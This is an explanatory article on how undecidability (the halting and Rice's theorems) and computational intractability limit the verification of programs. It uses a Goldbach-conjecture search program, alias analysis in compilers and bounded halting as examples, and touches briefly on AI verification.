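# Undecidability and computational intractability as limits on understanding programs and AI systems

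## What undecidability and intractability each say about analysing programs

Undecidability and computational intractability limit what anyone can find out about a computer program. A question about programs is undecidable when no single method answers it correctly for every program, however long the method runs. It is intractable when a method exists but its running time grows so fast with the size of the input that no computer could finish even ordinary inputs in a practical amount of time. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved the first undecidability theorems in 1936, before electronic computers existed. Computational complexity theory dates from a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Programmers cite both to explain why no one can completely check large software, and people now use the same theorems to argue about whether anyone can verify or understand an AI system.

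Undecidability and intractability can both leave an analysis tool running without an answer, but they call for different responses. A faster computer doesn't help with an undecidable question, but narrowing the question, for example to programs with a fixed amount of memory, can make it decidable. The narrower question may still take too much time or memory to answer in practice, but faster computers and better algorithms can help, and some programs are easier to analyse than others.

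### A running example

Pressler (2016), in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, uses about ten lines of code to show how small a program can be and still defeat verification. Here is a corrected version with plainer names and a loop added at the end:

```
boolean isPrime(int n) {
    if (n < 2) return false;
    for (int d = n - 1; d >= 2; d--)
        for (int s = n; s >= 0; s -= d)
            if (s == 0) return false;
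    return true;
}

int findPair(int x) {
    if (x <= 2 || x % 2 != 0) return 0;
    for (int i = x; i > 0; i--)
        if (isPrime(i) && isPrime(x - i)) return i;
    crash();
}

void search() {
    for (int x = 4; ; x += 2) findPair(x);
}
```

The function `isPrime` tries every number from 2 up to the one below its input as a divisor, using repeated subtraction. `findPair` takes an even number above 2 and looks for two primes that add up to it. If it finds a pair, it returns the larger prime. For 28 it returns 23, because 23 + 5 = 28. If there is no such pair, it reaches `crash()`. The loop in `search` tries 4, 6, 8 and so on until a crash stops it. For now, `int` means a whole number of any size, which no real machine provides.

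Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so the crash is reachable if and only if his conjecture is false. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for about 270 years when Pressler wrote. Wayne (2023) builds a similar search in *Turing kicked us out of Heaven*, an issue of the newsletter Computer Things, and describes the conjecture as one of the oldest problems in mathematics that is still unsolved.

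Pressler's original program lacks the line that rejects numbers below 2, so it treats 1 as a prime. It splits 4 into 3 + 1, and it would miss a counterexample x to Goldbach's conjecture whenever x − 1 was prime. This error does not affect his argument, because he uses the conjecture only to convince the reader that the program is hard to verify. If Goldbach had never made the conjecture, a reviewer would see nothing in the code to suggest that it is harder to verify than the code programmers meet every day.

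### Programs, decision problems and reductions

In the theory of computation, a program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow step by step. The standard machine is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis, to which nobody has found a counterexample, implies that a Turing machine can compute anything that a program in a real programming language can. So if no Turing machine can solve a problem, no Python or C program can solve it either.

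The theorems concern decision problems, which are yes/no questions asked of every member of an infinite family of inputs. An algorithm solves a decision problem only if it answers correctly on all of them. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, another issue of Wayne's newsletter, gives the example "Does x + y equal z?", asked of every triple of numbers. "Does this program halt on this input?", asked of every pair of a program and an input, is also a decision problem, and by Turing's halting theorem no algorithm solves it. "Does `search` ever stop?" may be very hard to answer, but it is a single question about a single program, so "undecidable" in this sense does not apply to it.

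Halting is at least semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever on a "no". The algorithm is to run the program and wait. If Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample, `search` will find it after finitely many rounds, but if there is none, no amount of waiting will establish that.

A single working algorithm proves a problem decidable, but proving it undecidable requires ruling out every possible algorithm. This is usually done by a reduction, which translates a problem already known to be undecidable into the new one. Suppose a tool could tell whether any two functions always give the same output. Wayne shows how to use it to decide whether any program p halts. He builds a function q that first runs p and then does exactly what some simple function g does. If p halts, q and g always agree, but if it doesn't, they differ because q never returns anything.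 The tool could therefore be used to decide whether p halts, which no algorithm can do in general, so no such tool can exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property, meaning a property of what a program computes rather than how its text is written.

### Cost and the complexity classes

Decidable problems differ enormously in how much computation they require. Complexity theorists express this amount as a function of input size, normally using the worst case, the input of each size that requires the most computation. The amount is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n², and exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

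A complexity class is the set of problems that some algorithm can solve within a given limit on resources such as time or memory. The least demanding of the five classes relevant here is P, the problems solvable in polynomial time. For example, checking whether a list is in alphabetical order is in P because it takes only one pass through the list.

NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a witness, a piece of evidence that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. Sudoku, generalised to grids of any size, is an example. Deciding whether a partly filled grid has a solution can take a long time, but a completed grid serves as a witness and is quick to check. Sudoku is also NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP can be reduced to it in polynomial time, so a fast method for Sudoku would give a fast method for all of them.

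PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount and leaves time free. One of Pressler's examples makes a small game. Two players take turns setting six switches, a to f, and the second player wins if the formula ((a and b) or c) and not d and (e or f) comes out true. Can the second player always win? A program can go through all 64 settings one after another in the same few cells of memory, which is why the problem fits in PSPACE even when there are many more switches. (The answer here is no. The first player turns off a and c, and the formula is false whatever happens next.)

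EXPTIME is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. One of them is whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board, without the rules that cut long games short. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem. NEXPTIME is to EXPTIME as NP is to P, so its witnesses may be exponentially long. One NEXPTIME problem is whether square tiles in a few given patterns of coloured edges can cover an N × N floor so that touching edges match. If N is 1,000,000, it takes only seven digits to write, but the witness is a finished floor of a trillion tiles.

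Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists know that EXPTIME is strictly larger than P, but whether NP is larger than P is the most famous open question in the field. Popular accounts are sometimes unclear about this. *The Limits of Computability*, in Communications of the ACM, states that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for Sudoku of arbitrary size, but its next paragraph correctly states that nobody has proved P and NP to be different. The question was still open at the end of November 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. The same report adds that even a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to use.

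Expert opinion on how long NP-complete problems take to solve has also shifted recently. Many theorists used to assume that a standard NP-complete problem needs exponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis). Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted this hypothesis. He lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% as a result, then raised it to 96% when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Most experts still believe that NP-complete problems need more than polynomial time, which is a weaker claim than needing exponential time and the most that "intractable" can safely mean for them.

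### Verifying, predicting and explaining

Arguments about the limits of analysis often confuse three tasks. One is verification, which means showing that a program has some property on all its inputs, for instance that `findPair` never crashes for any x. Testing cannot show this because there are infinitely many even numbers to try. An analysis is sound if it never declares a faulty program safe, and complete if it proves every safe program safe (this sense of "complete" is unrelated to "NP-complete"). Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a tool that flags every program as suspect is sound and a tool that passes every program is complete.

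Prediction concerns a single run of a program. For example, one can find out what `findPair` returns for 28 by running it. The halting problem also concerns a single run, but one with no time limit. If the limit is a thousand steps, running the program for that long shows whether it halts in time, but verification under the same limit still has to cover every input.

To explain a program is to give an account of how it works that a person can follow and use. Undecidability and intractability theorems apply to this task only once someone defines what counts as an explanation and turns the task into a decision problem, which has a yes/no answer. What the theorems then imply depends heavily on the definition, particularly for neural networks. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM, calls trained systems "completely incomprehensible" in algorithmic terms even though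 their builders know their structure.

Explaining code and deciding whether it has a given property are separate tasks, and one can succeed without the other. Anyone who knows what a prime is can explain every line of the running example, but the explanation doesn't help in deciding whether the crash is reachable. The reverse happened in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the AI model Claude. The proof is code for Lean, a system that checks each logical step mechanically. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives its size as about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge conceded his own summary of the parts Claude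 worked out "might make zero sense".

### Where people place the obstacle

One camp holds that undecidability is why nobody can fully verify software. Wayne concludes from undecidability that there can be no perfect bug finder and no perfect tool for checking that an update preserves old behaviour. He suggests in the other newsletter issue that the whole field of formal verification might be unnecessary if these questions were decidable. He answers the standard objection, that real computers have finite memory, by saying that a version of `search` that stops at 999,999,999,999,999 always halts but tests Goldbach's conjecture only up to that number. This is a good reply for questions that people mean to ask without a bound, but a weaker one for a program that will only ever run on 64-bit numbers.

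Wayne also admits in a footnote that he is imagining a halting detector that runs in feasible time. A detector that needed longer than the age of the universe would hardly help programmers, even if it advanced mathematical theory.

Pressler argues that the real obstacle to verifying programs is the amount of computation required. He compares verification with sorting a list and finding its largest element. Both tasks are impossible on an infinite list, but we can't infer from that how much they differ in difficulty on a finite one. Every real program runs on a finite machine, so an exhaustive search could in principle answer any question about its behaviour, but there are too many states to search. Turing expressed a similar view in a BBC discussion in 1952, when he said that the time a machine needs would involve "all the real technical difficulty". Some programmers go further than Pressler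 and deny that the halting theorem has any bearing on practical computing.

A third view is that the trouble lies in specifications, or in people. Turing warned in a 1947 lecture that a machine follows its instructions without any sense of proportion, so anyone who fails to say exactly what they mean will run into trouble. Machine-checked proofs have the same weakness. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about someone encoding the theorem wrongly, in which case Lean certifies something other than what the mathematicians meant. As for people, Pressler himself cites a 2014 study by Ding Yuan and colleagues of catastrophic failures in large distributed systems. In 92% of them, the software had explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly, and in 58%, simple tests of the error-handling code could easily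 have exposed the fault. No theorem prevented those programmers from building a working system, or Pressler from including the missing line about numbers below 2.

To find which limit applies to a given analysis, an analyst first checks whether an undecidability theorem covers the question. If one does, the analyst bounds memory or time, works out how much computation the bounded question takes, and finds its complexity class. The next step is to compare that worst case with the programs at hand and decide what the analysis can give up. Predicting a single run needs separate treatment. These steps are all needed before the results can safely be applied to verifying and interpreting neural networks, or used to judge the claim that undecidability makes advanced AI unverifiable.

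## Check whether an undecidability theorem covers the question

The halting theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Rice's theorem follows from it, and the proof that it follows shows which conditions a question must meet for Rice's theorem to apply.

### The halting theorem

Suppose someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that takes the text of any program p and any input x. It always returns an answer, and the answer is always right: true if p eventually stops on x, false if p runs forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the proof that is now most common, in which another program calls this function and then does the opposite of what it predicts:

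```
void contrary(String p) {
    if (halts(p, p)) {
        while (true) { }
    }
}
```

`contrary` takes the text of a program p and calls `halts` to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input. A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source file. `contrary` loops forever if `halts` returns true, and returns at once if `halts` returns false.

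When `contrary` runs on its own text, `halts` gives the wrong answer either way. If `halts` returns true, `contrary` loops forever, and if `halts` returns false, `contrary` stops. But `halts` was supposed to be right about every program, so no such function can exist.

Wrapping the same few lines of code around any real tool produces a program on which that tool gives a wrong answer or never answers. The program is different for each tool, so the proof does not produce a single program on which every tool fails.

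Most textbooks credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers*, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there. The paper's machines are meant to run forever and print the digits of a number. Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits, and he proved that no machine can determine which machines are circle-free. If one could, he could use it to build another machine that goes through all the circle-free machines in order and copies the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. This new machine would eventually reach itself and get stuck, because to find its next digit it would already need to have found that digit. Turing knew a shorter proof but thought it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong".

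Turing then showed that no machine can decide whether a given machine ever prints a 0. This is almost the halting problem, because anyone can alter a program to print a special symbol just before it stops. Hamkins and Nenu trace the halting problem itself to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and its name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis, but they still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

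### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended undecidability from halting to almost every question about what a program computes. The proof by reduction in *Rice's Theorem* (Keller, 2005) is short enough to give in full. Let P be a property of what a program computes, such as "returns the square of every input", and suppose that a tool decides P for every program.

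Start with a program that loops forever on every input. Assume that it lacks P, as it does in the example. (If it has P, use the property "lacks P" instead, since a tool that decides one decides the other.) Next, choose some program g that has P. Then, for any program p and input x whose halting is in question, write the same kind of function that Wayne used for equivalence:

```
int h(int w) {
    p(x);           // run p on x and ignore the result
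    return g(w);
}
```

If p halts on x, then h returns what g returns for every w, so h has P. If p runs forever on x, then h never reaches its second line for any w, so it behaves like the program that loops forever and lacks P. Given the text of h, the tool's answer would therefore reveal whether p halts on x, without anyone running h. The tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

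### A checklist for Rice's theorem

The proof works only under four conditions:

1. The property is semantic. The texts of h and g differ, so h inherits P from g only if P depends on what they compute.
2. Some programs have the property and some lack it. Otherwise a tool that always gives the same answer is right.
3. The question ranges over all programs in a Turing-complete language, meaning a language that can express anything a Turing machine can compute. The function h has to be able to contain any p.
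4. The tool must always answer and always be right. If it may reply "don't know", it can say so about h, and nobody learns anything about p.

The table applies these conditions to nine questions.

| Question | Result | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does this Python function return an integer on every input? | Undecidable | None |
| If a Java function declared `int` returns a value, is it an integer? | Decidable: always yes | Some programs must lack the property |
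| Does this Turing machine have under 100 states? | Decidable: count them | The property must be semantic |
| Does this program halt within 1,000 steps on this input? | Decidable: run it | The property must be semantic |
| Does this program return the square of every input? | Undecidable | None |
| Are these two programs equivalent? | Undecidable | None, if one of the two stays fixed |
| Does this program never dereference a null pointer? | Undecidable | Possibly the semantic one, but another proof applies |
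| Does `findPair` crash for some x? | Not a decision problem | The question must range over all programs |
| Can this pointer be null: yes, no or maybe? | Tools exist | The tool must always answer |

Whether a program stays within the 1,000-step limit is not a semantic property, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. The question stays decidable even if it covers every input. A Turing machine can read at most 1,000 symbols in 1,000 steps, which leaves a finite, though enormous, number of cases to try.

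On a strict reading, Rice's theorem doesn't cover whether a program ever dereferences a null pointer, which means trying to use the memory at a pointer that points to nothing. The property isn't semantic, because two programs can compute the same function even if only one of them dereferences a null pointer, catches the error and carries on. But a reduction from the halting problem shows that the question is still undecidable. For any program p and input x, we can write a program that runs p on x inside an interpreter that never dereferences a null pointer, then dereferences one on the next line. The error occurs if and only if p halts on x. Pressler uses the same kind of reduction in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* to show that no algorithm decides whether a program ever reaches a given state. A question that fails the checklist may therefore still be undecidable.

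The condition about Turing-complete languages is easy to misread. It might seem that a language in which every program halts would avoid the problem. Rice showed that it does not, at least for questions about the whole set of a program's outputs. He considered the primitive recursive functions, which correspond roughly to programs whose loops all have a limit fixed before they start. Here is a program of this kind, built from any p and x:

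```
int watch(int n) {
    if (haltsWithin(p, x, n)) crash();    // run p on x for n steps
    return 0;
}
```

Every call to `watch` finishes, since it runs p for only n steps. But it crashes for some n if and only if p halts on x. So no tool can decide, for every program with bounded loops, whether some input crashes it. `findPair` has only bounded loops, so whether it can crash is an instance of this problem. Limiting memory, however, does make these questions decidable.

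### Confirming a "yes" and confirming a "no"

Halting is semi-decidable because a finished run proves that the program halts. The run has finitely many steps, so one can write them all down and check that each follows from the one before. Hamkins and Nenu use this fact to show that if a program halts, the standard axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to prove it.

Watching a program run cannot show that it will never stop. That takes an argument covering infinitely many future steps, for example that a loop ends only when a counter reaches zero, and the counter starts above zero and only increases. Such arguments exist for many programs, but no system of axioms can prove this for every program that never stops without also proving something false. If one could, we could decide whether a program p halts on an input x by alternating between running p and listing the system's proofs. Eventually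 either p would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear, so this procedure would solve the halting problem. Turing made the same point about formulas in logic. If every formula or its negation were provable, a machine that listed all the proofs would eventually reach one or the other, and so could decide any formula.

A problem is decidable if both its "yes" and its "no" answers are semi-decidable. Halting is semi-decidable but not decidable, so non-halting cannot be semi-decidable. It follows that for any trustworthy system of axioms, some programs never halt but cannot be proved from those axioms to never halt. This limit on mathematics rarely affects ordinary code.

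Even for a program that does halt, no formula gives a safe limit on how long to wait. Pressler defines f(n) as the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states takes. No program can compute f(n) for every n, because anyone could then decide the halting problem by running a machine with n states for f(n) steps and concluding that it never halts if it was still running. When Pressler wrote, mathematicians already knew that f(6) exceeds 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ for machines with two symbols, and they have since raised that bound. He shows that the length of the shortest proof of halting grows just as uncontrollably. Searching for a proof of halting is easier only in that it always succeeds eventually if the program halts.

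The same asymmetry separates finding bugs from proving their absence. "Some input crashes this program" is semi-decidable, even though there are infinitely many inputs and the program may run forever on some of them. A tester can run the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. The tester will eventually find a crash if any input causes one, but otherwise the testing never ends.

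Rice used a similar interleaving and conjectured that one can confirm a property of a program's set of outputs only if finitely many outputs are enough to establish it. Other logicians later proved the conjecture. So one can confirm that a program returns 0 for some input, but not that it never returns 0 or that it returns infinitely many different values.

### Pointer aliasing in compilers

Undecidability also affects a question that compilers face whenever they try to make a program faster. Consider three lines of C:

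```
*p = 1;
*q = 2;
return *p;
```

The pointers p and q each hold a memory address. If the addresses differ, the code returns 1, and the compiler can skip the last read from memory. If they are the same, p and q are aliases and the code returns 2. *Alias Analysis* (Collberg, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of aliasing. Two pointers may-alias at some point in a program if they refer to the same location on at least one execution path to that point, and must-alias if they do so on every path.

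May-alias is undecidable without further assumptions. If code runs an arbitrary program and then sets the pointer q equal to p, the two pointers become aliases only if that program halts. Compiler researchers usually avoid such difficulties by assuming that execution can follow either branch of every `if`, regardless of the condition. The analysis then only has to consider the paths through the code, not determine which of them the program can take.

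Landi (1992), in *Undecidability of Static Analysis*, proved that may-alias is undecidable even when all paths are executable, and that must-alias is not semi-decidable, which is a stronger result. Ramalingam (1994), in *The Undecidability of Aliasing*, gave simpler proofs of both results. They hold for languages with `if` statements, loops, dynamic storage (memory that a program requests while it runs) and recursive data structures such as linked lists. C, Java and most other widely used languages have all four features. Linked structures can grow without limit, so a program can store unlimited data in the way its pointers connect.

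The assumptions matter, because simpler pointers are easier to analyse. Landi and Ryder had earlier classified aliasing problems by the language features that cause them, in *Pointer-induced Aliasing* (1991). With only single-level pointers, which point only to non-pointer data, a compiler can find the aliases in polynomial time, even across function calls. Other combinations of features make the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

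Undecidability theorems cover more than aliasing. A data-dependence analysis finds which earlier assignments could have supplied a value that the program now reads. A precise analysis must match each return from a function with the call that led to it, and each value read from a data structure with the place where the program stored it. Reps proved in *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis* that no algorithm can do both exactly for every program.

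Compilers work anyway because they do not need exact answers. In *Re: Aliasing fun* (2002), a message to the GCC compiler project's mailing list, a developer objects that undecidability is a problem only for someone who insists on an exact solution. To a compiler writer, it means that "analysis questions yield a three-way result: yes, no, and maybe". When the answer is "maybe", the compiler treats p and q as possible aliases and keeps the read from memory, so the program still returns the right result but may run a little slower.

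### How much undecidability matters in practice

Undecidability still matters to compilers. Landi's theorem guarantees that some "maybe" answers will always remain, however good alias analysis becomes. If a seller claims that a tool covers all C programs, always gives a definite answer and is always right about aliases, a buyer can know the claim is false without testing the tool.

Undecidability also affects how people design programming languages. Wayne's example in *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* is Rust, a language with strict rules about how programs use memory. He suggests that if an algorithm could decide whether any C program is memory-safe, we might not need Rust. As it is, Rust programmers accept a compiler that rejects some safe programs in exchange for a guarantee that the programs it accepts are memory-safe.

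Other claims about undecidability are too broad. A Georgia Tech lecturer writes in course notes that all problems of interest in static analysis, the analysis of programs without running them, are undecidable. One of the examples in the notes, whether a pointer can be null at a given line, is undecidable in general. But the problem Landi and Ryder studied for single-level pointers is also of interest, and a polynomial-time algorithm solves it under the usual assumption about paths.

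In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) argue on philosophical grounds that there is no general solution, meaning one that determines, for any software and any specification, whether the software satisfies the specification. Their first, short argument is that the halting theorem rules out a general solution because the specification could be that the program halts. This is correct, but they expect engineers to dismiss halting as a special case that can be ignored in practice. The work on aliasing is a good reply to such engineers, since compilers have to deal with aliases in ordinary code.

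Symons and Horner give a different argument in reply, which is supposed to hold even if the halting problem were solvable. It relies on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic about models, where a model of a set of axioms is any structure in which the axioms are true. The usual axioms of arithmetic are true of the whole numbers and of infinitely many other structures that contain extra "numbers". Symons and Horner assume that software satisfies a specification only if every model of the specification has a structure-preserving map to some model of the software. A specification that includes arithmetic has infinitely many models, and each takes at least some minimum time to check, so Symons and Horner conclude that complete verification would take forever.

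A proof from the axioms holds in all their models at once, just as a proof about all even numbers does not go through them one by one. Symons and Horner's argument wrongly assumes that each model needs a separate check. The same argument would apply to a one-line function that returns x + 1, which anyone can verify against the specification "returns x + 1". Symons and Horner discuss the objection that nobody who asks for arithmetic means the structures with extra numbers, but their argument fails even if those structures count. The halting theorem proves they are right that there is no general solution. It does not follow, as they also claim, that no software required to implement arithmetic can be completely verified.

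### All programs and this program

Undecidability means that no algorithm works for all programs, but we may still be able to find the answer for a particular program. Overlooking this is the most common mistake about undecidability. Wayne often meets it in the form "it's impossible to tell if a program will halt before running it". The function `isPrime` from the running example is a counterexample. Its outer loop counts d down to 2, and its inner loop subtracts d from s until s falls below zero, so we can prove without running it that it always halts.

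Rice and Turing both warn against this reading in their original papers. Rice follows his theorem with the remark "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Turing notes that although no general process identifies the circle-free machines, one can often show that certain classes of machines are circle-free. He also describes a sequence whose nth digit records whether the nth machine is circle-free. As far as he knew, people could work out any given number of these digits, but they would keep needing essentially new methods to find more.

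A yes/no question about a single program always has an algorithm that answers it correctly, because either `return true` or `return false` will do. Finding out which one is correct may be very hard, and in rare cases the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, but this is not undecidability in the sense of Turing's and Rice's theorems.

A reader can recognise the mistake by finding the step from all programs to a particular one, then replacing that particular program with a trivial one. If the argument would also show that nobody can verify a program that just returns 1, it is wrong. The same test works on arguments from Rice's theorem about a particular AI system. Anyone who claims that a particular program is hard to analyse needs evidence about that program. For `search`, the evidence is the long history of failed attempts to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture.

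## Put a bound on memory or time and count the cost

Turing's and Rice's theorems are about machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. Once memory or time is bounded, halting, crashing and the other undecidable questions in the table all become decidable. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation needed to answer them, which is often easy to estimate.

### With finite memory, a run halts or repeats a state

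A computer's state is the contents of its memory and registers, including its current position in the program. In a deterministic program, each state leads to exactly one next state, so a run that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same steps forever.

A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, so a run of more than 2ᵐ steps must visit some state twice. Unless the program reads input as it runs, it will then repeat the same steps forever. Running it for that long therefore shows whether it ever halts, crashes or prints a 0. A program that reads input may return to a state without looping forever, because the next input may differ. A tool can still explore every state that some input leads to, since there are at most 2ᵐ of them.

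The checker needs more memory than the programs it checks. If a halting checker for one-kilobyte programs fit into a kilobyte, with room left for the few extra lines of `contrary`, then `contrary` would also be a one-kilobyte program. The checker would be wrong about it for the same reason as before.

One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A machine going through a billion states a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. For a laptop with eight gigabytes, the number of states has about 20 billion digits. The method is practical only for very small memories. At a billion states a second, going through every state of a 30-bit memory takes about a second, and a 60-bit memory takes about 37 years.

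### The running example at 32, 64 and 128 bits

So far, `int` has meant a whole number of any size, but in Java it has 32 bits and holds values up to 2,147,483,647. Adding 2 to the largest even value wraps around to the most negative value, −2,147,483,648. So if `search` finds no counterexample among the positive numbers, it continues from the most negative number, and `findPair` returns 0 immediately for each negative number until `search` gets back to 4. It has then repeated a state, which proves that it never stops.

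The variables x, i, n, d and s take up 160 bits and so have about 10⁴⁸ possible states, but running `findPair` once for each even x is enough to find out whether the function can crash. Even this is slow with the code as written. `isPrime` needs about 46 billion subtractions to confirm a prime near two billion, and checking every 32-bit value would take over 700 years at a billion subtractions a second.

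A better algorithm reduces this to seconds. *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the web page of a project led by Tomás Oliveira e Silva, describes a program that finds primes with a sieve, which crosses out multiples instead of testing each number. The program checks a range of 10¹² numbers near 10¹⁸ in about 48 minutes on one core of a desktop processor. The table applies that speed to signed integers of three widths.

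| Width of `int` | Largest value | Time on one core | Can `findPair` crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2.1 × 10⁹ | About 6 seconds | No |
| 64 bits | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 840 years | Not for the first 43% of values; unknown for the rest |
| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Over 10²² years | Unknown for almost all values |

The 43% comes from *Empirical Verification of the Even Goldbach Conjecture and Computation of Prime Gaps* (Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi, 2014), which confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The computation took about 782 single-core years, and the project double-checked only the first tenth of the range. *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still gives this limit as the peer-reviewed record. A preprint, *Empirical Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture Beyond Four Quintillion* (2025), claims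 to reach 6 × 10¹⁸, but it has not been peer reviewed and relies on probabilistic primality tests, which can occasionally mistake a composite number for a prime and so hide a counterexample.

Finishing the 64-bit check would take roughly 500 more core-years, or about six months on a thousand cores, so the only obstacle is the expense. At 128 bits, the check would take a billion cores over a thousand times the age of the universe. Only a mathematical proof could realistically rule out a crash at that width, and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would rule one out at every width.

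### How long bounded halting takes

We can limit time instead of memory. Bounded halting is the problem of deciding whether a program p halts on an input x within n steps. The obvious method is to run p on x for n steps. A small change to the proof of the halting theorem shows that no method can be much faster on every program.

Suppose that `haltsBy(p, x, n)` always answers correctly and takes at most n/2 steps when n is large. Choose a large number N and write it into this program:

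```
void contraryBy(String p) {
    if (haltsBy(p, p, N)) {
        while (true) { }
    }
}
```

When `contraryBy` runs on its own text, `haltsBy` gives the wrong answer either way. If `haltsBy` returns true, `contraryBy` loops forever, so it does not halt within N steps. If `haltsBy` returns false, it has used at most N/2 steps, and `contraryBy` needs only a few more to copy its text and return, so `contraryBy` halts within N steps. The same contradiction arises whenever `haltsBy` leaves enough of the N steps for copying and returning, so any correct method must sometimes take nearly n steps.

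Pressler sketches this argument in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* and concludes that the time needed is proportional to n. He admits that his sketch ignores the overhead of simulating another machine. This doesn't affect the lower bound, since `contraryBy` just calls `haltsBy`, but it does affect the upper bound, because a checker that runs p has to look up each of p's instructions before carrying it out. On a machine that can reach any memory cell directly, this multiplies the time by a constant. If a Turing machine has to simulate machines with more tapes than it has, the best general method known takes about n log n steps, so the time needed is somewhere between n and n log n.

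Hartmanis and Stearns used a similar argument in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that machines can solve strictly more problems if their time limit increases enough. In the original version, the new limit had to be more than the square of the old one. We know from this theorem that EXPTIME is larger than P. Stockmeyer and Meyer report in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* that Manuel Blum explicitly considered a time-bounded version of the halting problem in 1966. For any given method, Blum's lower bound applies to infinitely many inputs, but not to all of them.

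Pressler goes too far when he writes that "we can't answer any question about the program faster than running it". This loop is a counterexample:

```
for (long k = 0; k < 1000000000000L; k++) { }
```

Like the halting theorem, the lower bound limits only methods that must work for all programs, so it cannot by itself show that simulation is the only way to predict what a particular program will do. For example, a reader can tell that an empty loop set to repeat a trillion times will stop without running it, and an optimising compiler may delete the loop altogether.

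### How the time limit is written

The complexity class of bounded halting depends on how we write the step limit n, which is part of the input. In unary notation, a limit of a million steps is written as a million marks. The input is then at least as long as the run, so a checker can simulate the run in polynomial time, and bounded halting is in P.

In binary, a million takes only 20 digits, and each extra digit doubles the number of steps allowed, so simulating the run can take exponential time in the length of the input. This version is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is in EXPTIME and every problem in EXPTIME reduces to it in polynomial time. Any problem in EXPTIME has a program that solves it within some exponential time limit. We can change that program to halt if the answer is "yes" and loop forever if it is "no". The answer is then "yes" exactly when the new program halts within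 roughly the same limit. The reduction takes polynomial time because an exponentially large limit has only polynomially many binary digits.

Since EXPTIME is larger than P, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the binary version, whether or not P equals NP. But writing the limit in unary or binary doesn't change how long a particular check takes. At a billion steps a second, checking a limit of a billion steps takes about a second either way.

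### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how much a similar limit, on the length of proofs, would help mathematicians. Church and Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide whether any given formula of first-order logic has a proof. Gödel asked how long a machine would need to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n, which is decidable because there are only finitely many possible proofs of that length.

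Gödel wrote that if the time grew only in proportion to n or n², the consequences would be of the greatest importance. A mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, it would be pointless to keep thinking about the problem. The machine could then take over the mathematician's work on yes/no questions, even though the general problem is undecidable.

Gödel thought that such slow growth was possible. In the passage that Pressler quotes, he says that adapting the undecidability proof seems to give only the estimate that the time is at least proportional to n. A linear lower bound is nearly exact for bounded halting, because simulation takes little longer, but it is far below the time needed to try every candidate proof, because the number of candidates is exponential in n. Gödel's problem is NP-complete when n is written in unary, so whether a fast method exists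 is the P versus NP question, which complexity theorists formulated 15 years later.

### Is undecidability just the limiting case of intractability?

Pressler argues that intractability becomes undecidability when the number of states is infinite. He reasons that verifying a program takes, in the worst case, at least as many steps as the program has states, and that a Turing machine can have infinitely many states, so verifying it can take infinitely long.

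Deciding whether given tiles can cover an N × N floor is NEXPTIME-complete when N is written in binary. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that the problem is undecidable when the floor is an infinite plane. Both proofs use tiles designed so that each row of the floor records a machine's memory at one step and the next row records it one step later. The size of the floor therefore limits how long a run it can record, and an infinite plane removes that limit.

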